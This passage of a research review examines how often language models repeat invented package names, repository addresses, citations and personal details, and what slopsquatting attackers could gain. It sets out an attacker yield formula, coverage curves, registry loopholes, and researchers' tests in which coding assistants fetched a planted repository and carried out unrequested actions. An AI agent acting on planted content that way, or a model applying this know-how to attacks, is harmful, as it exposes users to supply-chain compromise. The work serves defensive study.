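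In the repository data from Spira and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 answered the same request 100 times for each of the same ten recent projects. The average error rate fell from 99.9% with GPT-5.1 to 85.7% with GPT-5.2. Only two projects improved: errors fell from 100% to 2% for UI-TARS-desktop and from 99% to 55% for VoxCPM. Both versions were wrong every time for the other eight. The table gives the share of answers that contained each version's most frequent address.

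| Project | GPT-5.1, % | GPT-5.2, % | Most frequent address in GPT-5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| pageindex | 94 | 79 | Same wrong address |
| antigravity-manager | 86 | 82 | Same wrong address |
| DeepTutor | 80 | 98 | Same wrong address |
| oh-my-opencode | 67 | 59 | Same wrong address |
| Kronos | 34 | 47 | Same wrong address |
| vibe-kanban | 22 | 100 | Different wrong address |
| Archon | 17 | 38 | Different wrong address |
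| claudian | 13 | 98 | Different wrong address |
| UI-TARS-desktop | 82 | 98 | Correct address |
| VoxCPM | 22 | 45 | Correct address |

For five of the ten projects, the most frequent wrong address was the same in both versions. On average, those addresses appeared in 72% of GPT-5.1's answers and 73% of GPT-5.2's. The researchers tested librepods separately and found a similar result, with the same wrong address making up 81% of the older version's answers and 79% of the newer one's.

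The wrong addresses that changed between versions were mostly those GPT-5.1 had given inconsistently. For vibe-kanban, Archon and claudian, its most frequent address appeared in only 13% to 22% of answers, while GPT-5.2 gave a new wrong address in 38% to 100%. GPT-5.2 made fewer mistakes overall, but its remaining mistakes were more predictable: across the eight projects that both versions always got wrong, the average share of the most frequent address rose from 52% to 75%.

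This is a small comparison, with ten projects, one wording and no web search. The two models are also closely related, so names may carry over less often after a bigger change of model. For packages, the closest thing to a long-term comparison comes from Churilov, who reused the 2024 prompts of Spracklen and colleagues. The lowest rate in 2026 was 3.63%, almost the same as the 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo in 2024. But in 2024, models invented JavaScript packages more often than Python ones on average (21.3% against 15.8%), while in 2026 all five models invented Python packages more often. The studies used different models and checks, so this doesn't prove that the names changed, but similar overall rates don't mean that the invented packages are the same.

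Training might make some inventions more persistent. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) tracked inventions that models produced during the later stages of training, testing the models at successive checkpoints. In one experiment with a Qwen3 model and 1,955 questions, the average score on these inventions rose from 65.2 at the start to 74.7 at the sixth checkpoint. This fits the idea that a model can learn its own mistakes as though they were facts. However, scores also rose early for questions whose inventions appeared only near the end of training, so memorisation can't explain the whole increase. The checkpoints also come from a single training run, so they don't show whether an invention would carry over to the next release.

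No published study appears to track a set of invented names across several releases of a model. Much of the data for a first attempt already exists. Spracklen and colleagues offer their list of invented packages to verified researchers on request, and Churilov offers the 2026 responses on the same terms. Comparing the two would show how many of the names that models invented in 2026 had already appeared in their output in 2024. Testing later releases would also require some new prompts, because the 2024 prompts have been public since January 2025. Newer models may have been trained on them and may therefore do better on them than on questions from real users.

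## Invented citations, court cases and facts about people

Nobody can register a court case or a date of birth, so slopsquatting doesn't apply to them. These fabrications still mislead readers, damage reputations and end up in published papers, and it matters whether a model will repeat them. There is less evidence on this than for package names. Invented references seem to recur much less often than invented packages, but false details with few plausible values, such as a year, are more likely to recur.

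### Rerunning requests for references

*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023) took references that a model had generated and questioned the model about each one several times. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises the results, which are now dated. GPT-4 invented 47% of the computer science titles it generated, and Llama 2 7B invented 77%. The models usually recalled who wrote real papers but gave inconsistent author lists for invented ones. An invented reference may therefore count as repeated if only the title has to match, but not if the author list has to match too.

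*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) is the largest recent study to repeat the same requests. Naser asked ten small and mid-sized models without web search for papers on 101 topics, three times per topic, and used a program to look up the citations in three databases. Citations that a model gave in at least two of the three runs matched a real work 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those that appeared in only one run. Naser concludes that real citations are stable across runs and invented ones vary.

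These figures show how many repeated citations are real, not how many invented citations repeat. Naser doesn't publish how many citations recurred. If 300 of every 1,000 distinct citations did, about 33 of those 300 and 500 of the other 700 would have no match, so only 6% of the unmatched citations would have recurred. Even if 600 had recurred, the share would be just 19%. In the ten-run test of package names by Spracklen and colleagues, 61% of the invented names recurred at least once. Ten runs give a name more chances to recur than three, but that can't explain most of the gap, since 43% of the invented names recurred every time.

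Three runs are also too few to reliably show that a moderately common invention repeats. If a model invents a particular citation in 30% of runs, then about two-thirds of the three-run tests that catch it will contain it only once.

Another problem with the figures is that they probably count some real papers as hallucinations. Naser's program scored each citation from 0 to 100 on how closely its title, authors and year matched a database entry, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. But 58% of the citations it counted as hallucinated scored between 65 and 79, and when another model searched the web for 75 citations in that range, it judged 71 of them real. Counting the whole range as real would lower the overall hallucination rate from 41.7% to 17.4%. If a model garbled a real paper's title the same way every time, it would appear to be repeating an invented citation, so some of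 the 11% of repeated citations without a match are probably real papers.

The other problem is that the total seems to include citations the models didn't have to remember. The hallucination rate was 74.1% for requests for recent papers and 55.0% for requests for seminal ones. The overall rate of 41.7% is lower than both, so it must include other citations with a lower rate. These probably came from a third set of prompts, which gave the model a list of candidate papers and asked it to pick five. If the repetition figures also include these prompts, some real citations recurred only because the model was choosing from the same list each time.

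Agreement between models was also a good sign that a citation was real. Of the titles that came from a single model, 16.5% matched a real work, compared with 87.4% from two models and 97% from five or more. Agreement is a less reliable sign that a package is real, since all five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names.

Some research on "predictable" fabrications predicts only how many there will be. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and related their accuracy to model size and to how common the topic is. It gave each model each prompt only once, so it can't show whether the same false references would recur if the prompt were repeated.

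Variation alone doesn't show that a reference is invented, either. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) ran one prompt ten times on a system that searches the web and writes long reports. A typical report cited 79 web addresses, but two reports typically had only one or two in common (the median Jaccard similarity was just over 0.01). A search tool can find many real pages on the same subject, so we should expect low overlap even when every page exists.

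### False details with few alternatives

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a "self-consistent" error as a wrong answer that a model gives under greedy decoding and repeats, with the same meaning, in all 15 further samples at a temperature of 0.5. This is the most repeatable kind of factual error, and any detector that relies on disagreement between answers will miss it.

This is a strict standard, since an error with a repeat rate of 95% would appear in all 15 repeats only 46% of the time. But the low temperature makes it easier to meet. For example, suppose a wrong answer has an 80% chance at temperature 1 and there is only one alternative, with each answer one token long. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's chance rises to 94%, and its chance of appearing in all 15 repeats rises from about 4% to 40%. The share of errors that count as self-consistent therefore depends heavily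 on the settings.

The best recent evidence on facts about people compares different models rather than repeated runs of the same model. In *MonperrusBench*, the computer scientist Martin Monperrus (2026) asked roughly 30 models for his biography and checked every answer from personal knowledge. Thirteen models made no errors. Among the rest, three gave 2007 as the year of his PhD and two gave 2009, when the correct year is 2008. Three models, two of them versions of Grok, falsely said he had won a European Research Council grant. Five models invented a research group, but each gave a different name.

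This pattern makes sense, because there are only a few plausible years for a PhD but a great many plausible names for a research group. Two models can easily give the same wrong year without having learned it from the same source. Each model answered only once, so the test doesn't show whether any of them would repeat the error. Having few possible answers doesn't guarantee repetition either, since one model gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai.

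There is even less evidence on court cases. Damien Charlotin's database collects legal decisions confirming that somebody submitted AI-hallucinated material to a court. It had 116 entries from 12 countries in May 2025, according to the software developer Willison. Counting how often the same invented case appears in unrelated proceedings in the database would test for repetition, but nobody appears to have published such a count.

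### Names planted in the prompt

Several benchmarks test how models respond when the user supplies an invented name. Almost every answer that treats the name as real repeats it, so the repetition reveals little about how reproducible the model's own fabrications are. Answers can still differ in whether they treat the name as real and which details they add.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, built 62,411 nonexistent terms and names by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models whether each thing existed, or asked about it as though it did, and counted any answer that didn't abstain as a hallucination. For the six models tested on the full set, the rate was 16.2% when the question was whether the thing existed and 33.4% when it was what the thing meant. The gap was wider for some newer models on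 a smaller set of terms:

| Model | "Does it exist?", % | "What does it mean?", % |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 40.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 |

A low fabrication rate can partly reflect general caution. Qwen 3 8B was one of the best models at abstaining, but it also tended to abstain more often when asked about real things. Jung and Gonen add that chat products often avoid these errors by searching the web first and finding nothing.

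The rates in *PhantomBench* don't show whether models repeat the same invented details. In one example, it asked three models for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", which never happened. Gemma 3 placed it in North Tarrytown, New York. Mistral 7B said the event wasn't widely known, then described a collision at Los Angeles airport in 2017. Qwen 3 said it knew of no such event, then described a derailment near Atlanta in the same year. Because the question already mentioned a crash, a study of repetition would need to rerun it and compare the details each model added, which *PhantomBench* doesn't do.

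Even an answer that correctly rejects the planted name can contain a new invention. Jung and Gonen read 64 such answers and found false information about related topics in 11 of them.

In the programming benchmark *Refusing the Impossible*, the prompt explained 34% of the variation in outcomes and the model explained 15%. Of the 270 prompts, 33 misled at least 16 of the 17 models. Presenting the same task as routine work instead of a question raised the hallucination rate by 21 percentage points. MiniMax-M3 accepted a nonexistent npm package planted in the prompt and added the false claim that it came from Microsoft, which could make a user less likely to check the registry.

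Two early legal studies also made limited use of planted names. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) asked four models whether real court cases existed, then asked the same about made-up ones. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 tended to say yes to any case, real or fake. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) included two questions for legal research tools about the career of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. Questions like these test whether a model challenges a false premise, but not which cases it would invent for a lawyer who asked for precedents.

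Naser tried to test whether models volunteer citations when nobody asks for them, but the instructions explicitly told the models not to cite papers. None of the 3,030 answers in that part of the study contained a citation. Naser concludes that requests for citations cause the fabrications, though the result mainly shows that the models obeyed the instructions. A better test would ask an ordinary question without mentioning citations.

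### One phantom article in many bibliographies

The clearest example of an invented reference that keeps returning is an article called "Education governance and datafication". The education researcher Ben Williamson, who edits a journal, found it in December 2025 in the bibliography of a submitted manuscript, which named Williamson as the author. Williamson had never written it. In Williamson's account, which Pam (2026) reposted as *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, a web search soon turned up a second version:

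| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Williamson | Williamson and Piattoeva |
| Year | 2021 | 2022 |
| Journal | European Educational Research Journal | Education and Information Technologies |

Both versions are plausible because Williamson works on these subjects and has written with Nelli Piattoeva. Williamson later told *The Observer* that the article had acquired a "life of its own", according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026).

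In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Tay found that one version of a reference to a nonexistent article had 43 citations on Google Scholar. When Google Scholar can't match a reference to a document, it may create an entry from the reference alone, marked "[CITATION]". A reader who finds the entry may assume that the article exists and cite it too. Tay therefore suspects that some people copy the reference from Google Scholar or from one another's bibliographies, while models sometimes retrieve it from the web and sometimes generate similar references independently.

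Some of the papers that contain the phantom reference are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If those dates are right, people probably made the original mistake, but Tay warns that the papers come from poor sources and may be misdated.

A later study collected 137 papers containing versions of the phantom reference. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises its conclusion that the references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Nearly 30% of the cases were duplicates. The study also examined ten AI-generated essays on related subjects, and one of their false references exactly matched the most common version of the phantom. This is good evidence that models can spread the same false reference to new documents. It doesn't prove that they invent it independently,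 because a model with web access could have copied it from a page that cites it.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by asking a model for references many times with web search turned off. If the phantom reference still appeared often, the model couldn't be copying it from the web while answering. The model might still have learned it in training, so the test should include an older model whose training data ended before the phantom first appeared anywhere. Tay doubts that a few false references in training data could have much influence, but knows of no study that has tested this.

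Papers whose authors copied a reference from one another are likely to share neighbouring references and small typing errors, while separate runs of a model are more likely to combine the same title with different journals and years. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a model that strongly favours one version could produce an identical reference every time, and people introduce variations when they copy.

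An invented citation can come from a style guide rather than from a model or another paper. *Education report calling for ethical AI use contains over 15 fake sources* describes a Canadian report that cites a nonexistent 2008 film called "Schoolyard Games". The exact citation appears in a University of Victoria style guide as a fictional example of formatting. If several reports cited this film, the style guide would be a likelier explanation than several models inventing it independently.

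False references predate chatbots. *GhostCite* (2026) found a nonexistent conference paper called "Heimdallr" in the bibliography of a 2022 security paper, but couldn't trace where the reference came from. It attributes another false reference, in a 2025 paper, to a language model because the author names are generic and the journal title is plausible. Those features are weaker evidence that a model invented the reference than rerunning a model and getting the same reference again.

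Faulty extraction can make the problem look larger than it is, as it did for packages. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of citations in 50 survey papers couldn't be traced. The corrected version, which used the papers' source files instead of text extracted from PDFs, found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Anyone looking for the same phantom in several papers would need to confirm that it actually appears in their bibliographies.

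### Pages that seem to confirm an invention

If a model's fabrications are predictable, an attacker could publish a page or paper that appears to confirm one. A user who checked the model's answer would then find support for it, and so might a model with web search. Unlike in slopsquatting, the attacker wouldn't need to control a particular name, since anybody can write about an imaginary event or put an invented title on a paper.

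Parts of this have already happened by accident. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the Williamson article, he got an answer that the article existed, which pointed to a page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the article as fake, depending on the prompt. In December 2024, Willison searched Google for "Encanto 2" and got an AI-written summary of the film, with a release date and plot. The film didn't exist, and the details came from a website where fans post their own ideas for sequels. The fans weren't trying to mislead a model, and the model hadn't invented the film before they wrote about it.

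It also looks feasible for an attacker to deliberately publish a page supporting a false citation or biographical claim that models tend to invent. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* found AI-written papers listed alongside reputable research and warned that they could be used to manipulate evidence. But it covers papers that somebody generated and posted, not papers written to match a reference that models were already inventing. There appears to be no documented case of anyone predicting such a claim and then publishing a page to support it.

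People have used the same regularity for harmless purposes. Willison describes how the music service Soundslice added support for importing guitar tablature after noticing that users were trying to do it because ChatGPT was telling people they could. The programmer Steve Yegge repeatedly added commands to Beads, his command-line tool for AI agents, that agents had wrongly assumed it had. In both cases, the developers saw users or agents act on the inventions often enough to make them worth building.

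### Proving a false statement about a person

Suppose a model falsely tells someone that a named person has a criminal conviction. If the model repeats the claim in 90% of runs, the person can give the prompt to the developer or a regulator, and three attempts will almost certainly reproduce the claim. If the repeat rate is 2%, ten attempts have an 18% chance of reproducing it at least once, and 100 attempts have an 87% chance.

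Failing to reproduce a statement about a person is weak evidence that the model never produced it. If many people have asked about the person, it also doesn't show that the harm is small. When the statement can't be reproduced, the complainant depends on a record of the original conversation, including the date, the product and the full prompt.

If somebody asks a model why a person went to prison, the developer can argue that the user introduced the false claim and the model only repeated it. The claim is stronger evidence that the model fabricated it if it appears in response to a neutral request for a biography, made in a new conversation.

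Counting only exact repeats can understate the harm to a person. Suppose 40 of 100 generated biographies of someone falsely accuse them of a crime, naming ten different crimes four times each. Each accusation has a repeat rate of only 4%, but a reader of one biography has a 40% chance of seeing a false accusation. It would be easy to show that the model falsely accuses this person of crimes, even though any particular accusation would be hard to reproduce.

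A fix to one product can also hide a problem that remains in another. In 2024, the ChatGPT apps stopped with an error whenever they were about to produce certain people's names. Willison reports that OpenAI's interface for developers was unaffected. Testing only the app couldn't have shown whether the underlying model still made false statements about those people.

Reproducibility matters less when a false statement has already been published. In May 2026, *The New York Times* corrected an article that presented an AI-generated summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a direct quotation. The newspaper could check the quotation against his speech, whether or not the AI tool would produce the same words again.

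The clearest recent ruling is a German decision that made Google liable for errors in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. In June 2026, Willison quoted Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on the decision. They argue that a company that hired people to write such summaries would be liable for inaccuracies, so using AI shouldn't excuse it. Their argument doesn't depend on how often an error recurs, but a claimant would still have to prove that the summary appeared, which is easier when others can reproduce it.

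## Estimating what repetition is worth to an attacker

Nobody can own an invented court case, but an outsider who registers an invented package name may receive everyone who follows it. Multiplying five quantities gives a rough estimate of how many people that would be:

$$Y = N \cdot f \cdot c \cdot r \cdot u$$

- *N* is the number of requests that users send.
- *f* is the share of answers that contain a fabricated name.
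- *c* is coverage, the share of those fabrications that fall on a list of names the attacker has chosen.
- *r* is the share of that coverage that the attacker can actually register.
- *u* is the chance that a person or program follows the name without checking it.

The result, *Y*, is the number of times somebody fetches the attacker's content.

Suppose users send a million requests and 5% of the answers, or 50,000, contain an invented package. If one name accounts for 40% of these, it appears in 20,000 answers. If the model instead picks evenly among a thousand names, each appears in 50. Now suppose an attacker can register any of these names, and users install the invented package without checking it in one of every hundred cases. An attacker who registered the common name would get 200 installations, while one who registered a rare name would get half an installation on average.

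The fabrication rate is 5% in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Even if a new version of the model cut the rate to 0.5%, the common name would still appear in 2,000 answers, 40 times as many as the rare name did at 5%. Churilov's claim that a rate of 3.6% to 5.0% "keeps slopsquatting economically viable" may be true, but the rate alone doesn't establish it.

Multiplying averages can also mislead, because the five quantities affect one another. Suppose one name accounts for 40% of the fabrications and the registry blocks it, while 60 other names account for 1% each and can all be registered. An outsider could register 60 of the 61 names, or 98%, but those names account for only 60% of the fabrications. Calculating the yield for each name separately and then adding the results is safer.

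Any such estimate will be rough. Researchers can measure *f* and *c*, but only the companies that run the models know *N*, registries don't publish everything that determines *r*, and there is very little data on *u*. If each of these five quantities is uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about twelve.

### Coverage curves and what they leave out

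A coverage curve shows how much an attacker would gain from each additional name. To draw one, a researcher ranks the invented names from most to least frequent and plots the running total of their shares. The curve rises steeply and then flattens if a few names dominate, and is a straight line if all names are equally common.

Yuan and colleagues calculated such curves from their repetition test, which ran 500 prompts ten times each on seven configurations. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the 25 most frequent invented names covered 63% of its fabricated recommendations, and 50 names covered 96%. For all seven configurations together, 500 names covered 57%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a cheaply collected list of a few hundred names would reach most victims.

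The coverage may not carry over to other prompts, because it was measured on the same 500 prompts that supplied the names. Suppose a model invents a different name for each of 100 prompts. A list of those 100 names would cover all the fabrications on these prompts and possibly none on any others.

Sonnet's curve looks a lot like this. Suppose about 50 of the 500 prompts led it to invent a skill, each with a different name. Sonnet gave its dominant name in all ten runs for about half of these prompts, and in 7.8 runs on average. The top 25 names would then have about 250 mentions, and all 50 would have about 390. If other names added about 10 mentions, for a total of 400, the top 25 would cover 62.5% and all 50 would cover 97.5%, very close to the published figures. This is a reconstruction, because Yuan and colleagues don't report how many prompts led Sonnet to invent a name. But if it is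 right, 50 names cover nearly all the mentions because only about 50 prompts led Sonnet to invent one.

The main test also suggests that the 96% wouldn't hold for other prompts. There, Sonnet invented 2,982 distinct names in response to 15,000 prompts. Each of the 2,932 names outside a list of 50 must have appeared at least once. For the 50 to cover 96% of all mentions, Sonnet would have had to mention invented skills more than 73,000 times, or about five times per prompt, even though it named no skill at all for a quarter of the prompts. (The study's counts of invented names don't all agree with one another, but the 2,982 would have to be wrong by a large factor to change this.)

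The pooled figure of 57% is less impressive than it sounds, because reaching it on 500 prompts takes 500 names, or one per prompt. It also weights each configuration by how many names it invented in the test, and real users are unlikely to be spread across products in those proportions.

A researcher can correct the main problem with held-out prompts, which are prompts kept aside while the list of names is drawn up. The first step is to group prompts that ask for nearly the same thing, so that close copies don't end up on both sides. Half of the groups then supply the ranked list and the other half supply the test. If $L_k$ is the set of the *k* most frequent names from the first half and $m(n)$ is the number of times the name *n* appears in answers to the second half, the coverage is

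$$C(k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in L_k} m(n)}{\sum_{n} m(n)}$$

where the lower sum includes every fabricated name in the second half. Running the test prompts a month later, or on a different model, would show how quickly the list loses value.

Nobody appears to have published such a curve for skills or packages. Churilov's package data suggest that coverage on new prompts would be well above zero. At least 330 (35%) of the answers in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a package contain a name that also appeared for another prompt. An attacker who had seen all the other prompts could have predicted those names, but would have had to register hundreds of names to cover them. Many of the prompts are similar, so a stricter test that separated similar tasks would probably give a lower figure.

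### Names that outsiders can't register

Registries block some invented names, and these may be among the most frequent. npm's *New Package Moniker rules* forbid a new package whose name differs from an existing one only in punctuation. For example, nobody can publish react_native because react-native exists. PyPI prohibits some names because they resemble existing packages or pose a security risk, and its similarity check rejects others. It also blocks the names of Python's standard modules by default.

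These rules make a large difference to Churilov's 104 universal names, which all five models invented and which account for 42% of all mentions of invented packages. Outsiders could register only 41 of the Python names and 12 of the npm names on Churilov's earlier list. If all 41 are still on the corrected list and are mentioned as often as the other Python names there, the registrable universal names would account for about 19% of mentions.

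Even 19% may be too high. Names one character away from a registered package make up 62% of the mentions of universal Python names, and a similarity check is more likely to reject those than other names. PyPI hasn't published which 41 names were open, so nobody outside PyPI can do the calculation properly.

A name that is missing from a package registry may still be unavailable. In the forum thread *Checking if a package name is allowed or forbidden/reserved on PyPI*, a user had found a missing name that they couldn't register. Another participant suspected that PyPI had blocked it after somebody uploaded malware under it, and explained that the registry's public interface doesn't show such blocks. A study that treats every missing name as registrable will therefore overestimate the risk. Asking the registry, as Churilov did, is better than trying to register the names.

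On GitHub, an attacker's main obstacle is that somebody else already has the account name. GitHub considers releasing a taken name only in response to a trademark complaint, so even an abandoned account keeps outsiders from using addresses under it. According to GitHub's *Username reference*, when the owner of a popular project renames an account, GitHub permanently retires the old combination of owner and project, so an attacker can't take over that address if a model repeats it.

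In tests by Spira and colleagues, six models answered 6,000 requests to clone ten recent projects, and 27% of the answers contained an address that an outsider could have registered. The share ranged from 2.8% to 58% across projects. Depending on the model, 34% to 64% of addresses named an existing GitHub owner who had nothing to do with the project.

They also ranked the addresses for each project by their average share across the six models. They report that registering the top address would intercept between 9% and 35% of hallucinated addresses, depending on the project. The figures need some correction:

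- The lowest value in their own table is 13.9%, not 9%.
- For three of the ten projects, the top address is the correct one.
- For two others, the account in the top address already belonged to somebody.

That leaves five projects whose most common address an outsider could have registered. Those addresses had shares of 23% to 35%. For the other five projects, the most common registrable address ranked between seventh and tenth.

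The reported coverage of the top five addresses, which ranges from 24% for Kronos to 84% for UI-TARS-desktop, has the same problem. In both cases, none of the five addresses was open to registration, so an attacker would have gotten zero coverage from them.

An average across models can also hide large differences between users of different models. The top invented address for the project vibe-kanban has an average share of 23%, but GPT-5.2 gave it in all 100 answers and Claude Opus 4.5 never did. An attacker would reach nearly everyone who asked GPT-5.2 without a search tool and nobody who asked Opus.

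Registering a name may not be enough for an attack either. ClawHub, the skill registry, made this point to Spira and colleagues, saying that it scans uploads and can block downloads. It was also considering whether to reserve high-risk names. The researchers cite other work in which simple techniques got past such scanners. They never uploaded anything malicious, so their tests don't show how long a harmful skill would have stayed available. GitHub replied that creating repositories under available names is expected behaviour and didn't treat the report as a security problem.

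### End-to-end tests in production assistants

Spira and colleagues also tested what happens after somebody registers an invented name. They registered the most common false address for librepods, the AirPods project, and put a harmless copy of the real project there. They used test instructions, confined to their own machines, to see whether coding assistants would carry out actions the user hadn't asked for. They ran eight tests of 20 trials each on six products. The assistants fetched the planted repository in 35% to 100% of trials, and in 20% to 65% they also carried out the unwanted action.

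The two stages can rank products differently, as four of the tests show:

| Assistant | Fetched the planted repository, of 20 | Also carried out the unwanted action, of 20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Windsurf | 20 | 13 |
| Cursor CLI | 17 | 6 |
| Cline | 11 | 9 |
| Copilot Chat | 7 | 7 |

Cursor CLI fetched the repository more than twice as often as Copilot Chat but led to about the same number of successful attacks. How often an assistant reaches an impostor's address is therefore a poor measure of how often harm results.

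For skills, they tested OpenClaw with three models, as well as two related assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, with ten trials each. Overall success ranged from 40% to 100%. The researchers calculated it by multiplying how often the assistant installed the harmless copy from the registry by how often it carried out the unwanted action once they had altered the copy on their own machine. They measured these two rates separately. The 40% came from GPT-5.4 Codex, which sometimes refused and was the only model to inspect the skill's files fully before running them.

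The results show that the whole chain works in several products, but there were too few trials to rank the products in detail. Four successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from 6% to 44%, and 13 out of 20 with a rate from 41% to 85%. Ten out of 10 are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%.

They also don't estimate how often ordinary requests end in an attack. All the repository trials used one recent project, whose address models usually got wrong when they couldn't search. Models without tools gave a wrong address for the famous older projects only 0.9% of the time, so nearly all trials with those projects would have failed at the first step. The researchers also acted as the user. They never checked the address, and in some products they asked an ordinary follow-up question that led the assistant to read the planted files. The results therefore reflect the user behaviour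 most favourable to the attacker.

### When the agent does the installing

A developer who gets a package name from a chatbot still has to install the package. They may first check its registry page and notice that it appeared last week or that hardly anyone uses it. Nobody knows how many developers do this. Yuan and colleagues say it would take a controlled user study to find out whether real users install the skills that agents invent. Their own test covered only one name, and the researchers told the agent to install it.

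An agent that installs software itself can remove this check, because the same program invents the name, fetches whatever is published under it and then acts on it. In the example with 20,000 answers, raising *u* from 1% to 100% would increase installations from 200 to 20,000, with no change in how often the model fabricates.

Some products ask the user for permission, but Yuan and colleagues note that the permission request for a skill often shows only its name, and an invented name usually looks reasonable. In Spira and colleagues' tests, Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes went from the user's request to the unwanted action without the user sending another message. Cline also approved certain commands by default.

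Skills may be riskier than packages in this respect. As Yuan and colleagues point out, a wrong package usually has to get through the build tools and perhaps a colleague's review before it affects the finished application. A skill goes straight into the agent's instructions. The difference is smaller for the developer's own computer, because a package can run code during installation, before any review.

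Automation can also lower *u*, because an agent can check every name. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, made no errors in Cursor CLI, where it usually searched first. An estimate should therefore use a separate value of *u* for each product and each permission level that users commonly give it.

### Why prediction may matter less

The estimate so far assumes that an attacker chooses names carefully. But uploading a package is free, as Churilov notes, so an attacker might register every name that a model has ever invented. In the example with a thousand equally likely names, registering all of them reaches 50,000 answers instead of 50, which is more than the dominant name reaches in the other example.

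Mass registration on this scale has already happened. Cybersecurity News' *PyPI Bans Inbox.ru Domains Following Massive 1,500+ Fake Project Uploads* describes a campaign that began on 9 June 2025 and used more than 250 accounts to upload over 1,500 empty projects. For comparison, the five models in Churilov's study together invented 2,282 distinct package names. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) suggests the campaign may have been a "dry run" for a later attack. Neither source shows that the uploader took the names from a model's answers.

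This weakens the case for ranking names, but repetition still matters, because a name that models never repeat is worthless to an attacker, however easy it is to register. Mass registration is also conspicuous. PyPI's administrators first heard about the campaign on 8 July, about a month after it began, from a user whose model had recommended a project that didn't exist. They then blocked new registrations from the email provider the accounts had used. A registry that watches for bursts of uploads would probably notice 1,500 new projects sooner than a single one, so a highly repeatable name is still worth more to an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed.

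An attacker may also guess names without measuring how often models repeat them. In the forum thread *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a developer worries about every package name made of "mcp-" and a noun. (MCP is a protocol that connects language models to outside tools.) Ranking individual names by repeat rate would reveal little about the risk from a whole family of plausible names. Invented GitHub addresses follow a similar pattern, since models often give a project's owner the same name as the project.

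The popularity of the subject can matter as much as the stability of the name. For a single name *n*, the expected number of answers that contain it is

$$\sum_x N_x \, p(n \mid x)$$

where $N_x$ is how often users send the prompt *x* and $p(n \mid x)$ is the name's repeat rate for that prompt. A name that returns every time for a question that 100 people ask each month appears in 100 answers. One that returns only 2% of the time for a question that 100,000 people ask appears in 2,000. A ten-run test would probably miss the second name altogether.

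Studies of invented names can't calculate this sum because they don't have the $N_x$, and the available substitutes are poor. For example, ClawHub counted 212,000 installs of the popular skill whose name assistants nearly always shortened to the same unregistered name. That count mostly reflects people who reached the real skill. It doesn't show how many people ask an assistant to install it, or how many of those people use the test's wording.

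Models also tend to fabricate less about popular things, because those appear more often in their training data. The main exceptions are projects that became popular after a model's training ended, since many people ask about them but the training data doesn't cover them. That is why Spira and colleagues chose projects from GitHub's list of trending repositories. The opportunity is temporary, since interest may fade, a later model may learn the right address, or the application may start searching before it answers. A name's yield could drop to almost nothing even if its repeat rate stayed at 100%.

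## What has happened to invented names in practice

Registry records show when someone registered an invented name, and download counts show roughly how often people and programs downloaded it. There is almost no record of why anyone did either, so most claims about real attacks rest on inference.

### How often people register invented names

The best data on the registration of invented names come from an accidental leak. On 29 April 2026, Churilov privately sent PyPI's security team and Socket the list of names that all five tested models had invented. The next day, Churilov mistakenly put the same list in the study's public code repository. A copy in an open archive was also downloaded 20 times. Churilov noticed in July but didn't remove the last copies from the repository's history and the archive until 7 November, and another user's copy is still public.

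The list was therefore public for about six months, while most of the other invented names had never appeared anywhere. Churilov used this to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. After the corrected validation, 104 of the published names still counted as invented. The main comparison group was the 128 unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented. Churilov matched the two groups by name length and by how often the models gave the names, which left 87 published and 101 unpublished names.

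| Names compared | Published names registered | Unpublished names registered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Matched names (main test) | 0 of 87 (0%) | 2 of 101 (2.0%) |
| All invented names | 1 of 104 (1.0%) | 24 of 2,178 (1.1%) |

In the main test, the registration rate was 2.0 percentage points lower for published names than for unpublished ones, with a 95% interval from 6.9 points lower to 2.5 points higher. Publication had no visible effect, but the test was small. It could reliably have detected an effect only if publication had raised the rate from 1% to about 10.5% or more.

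Registry rules may also partly explain why there were no registrations. Outsiders could register only 53 of the 127 names that Churilov originally reported. If the same share of the 87 names was open, outsiders could have registered only about 36 of them. Even if the true registration rate among those 36 were 8%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no registrations.

It also isn't clear that any attacker saw the list, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if somebody advertised it. Thirteen of the 104 names also appeared in the paper, where more people were likely to see them. Somebody registered one of those 13, with a package that contained no code, and nobody registered any of the other 91. That difference could easily be chance.

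Of the 24 unpublished names that somebody registered, one carried malware, and npm removed it. Another was an empty package whose publisher described it as a name reservation. The other 22 contain files that Churilov didn't inspect, so they could be anything from ordinary projects to attacks. Half of the names were registered within 89 days, and all within 153.

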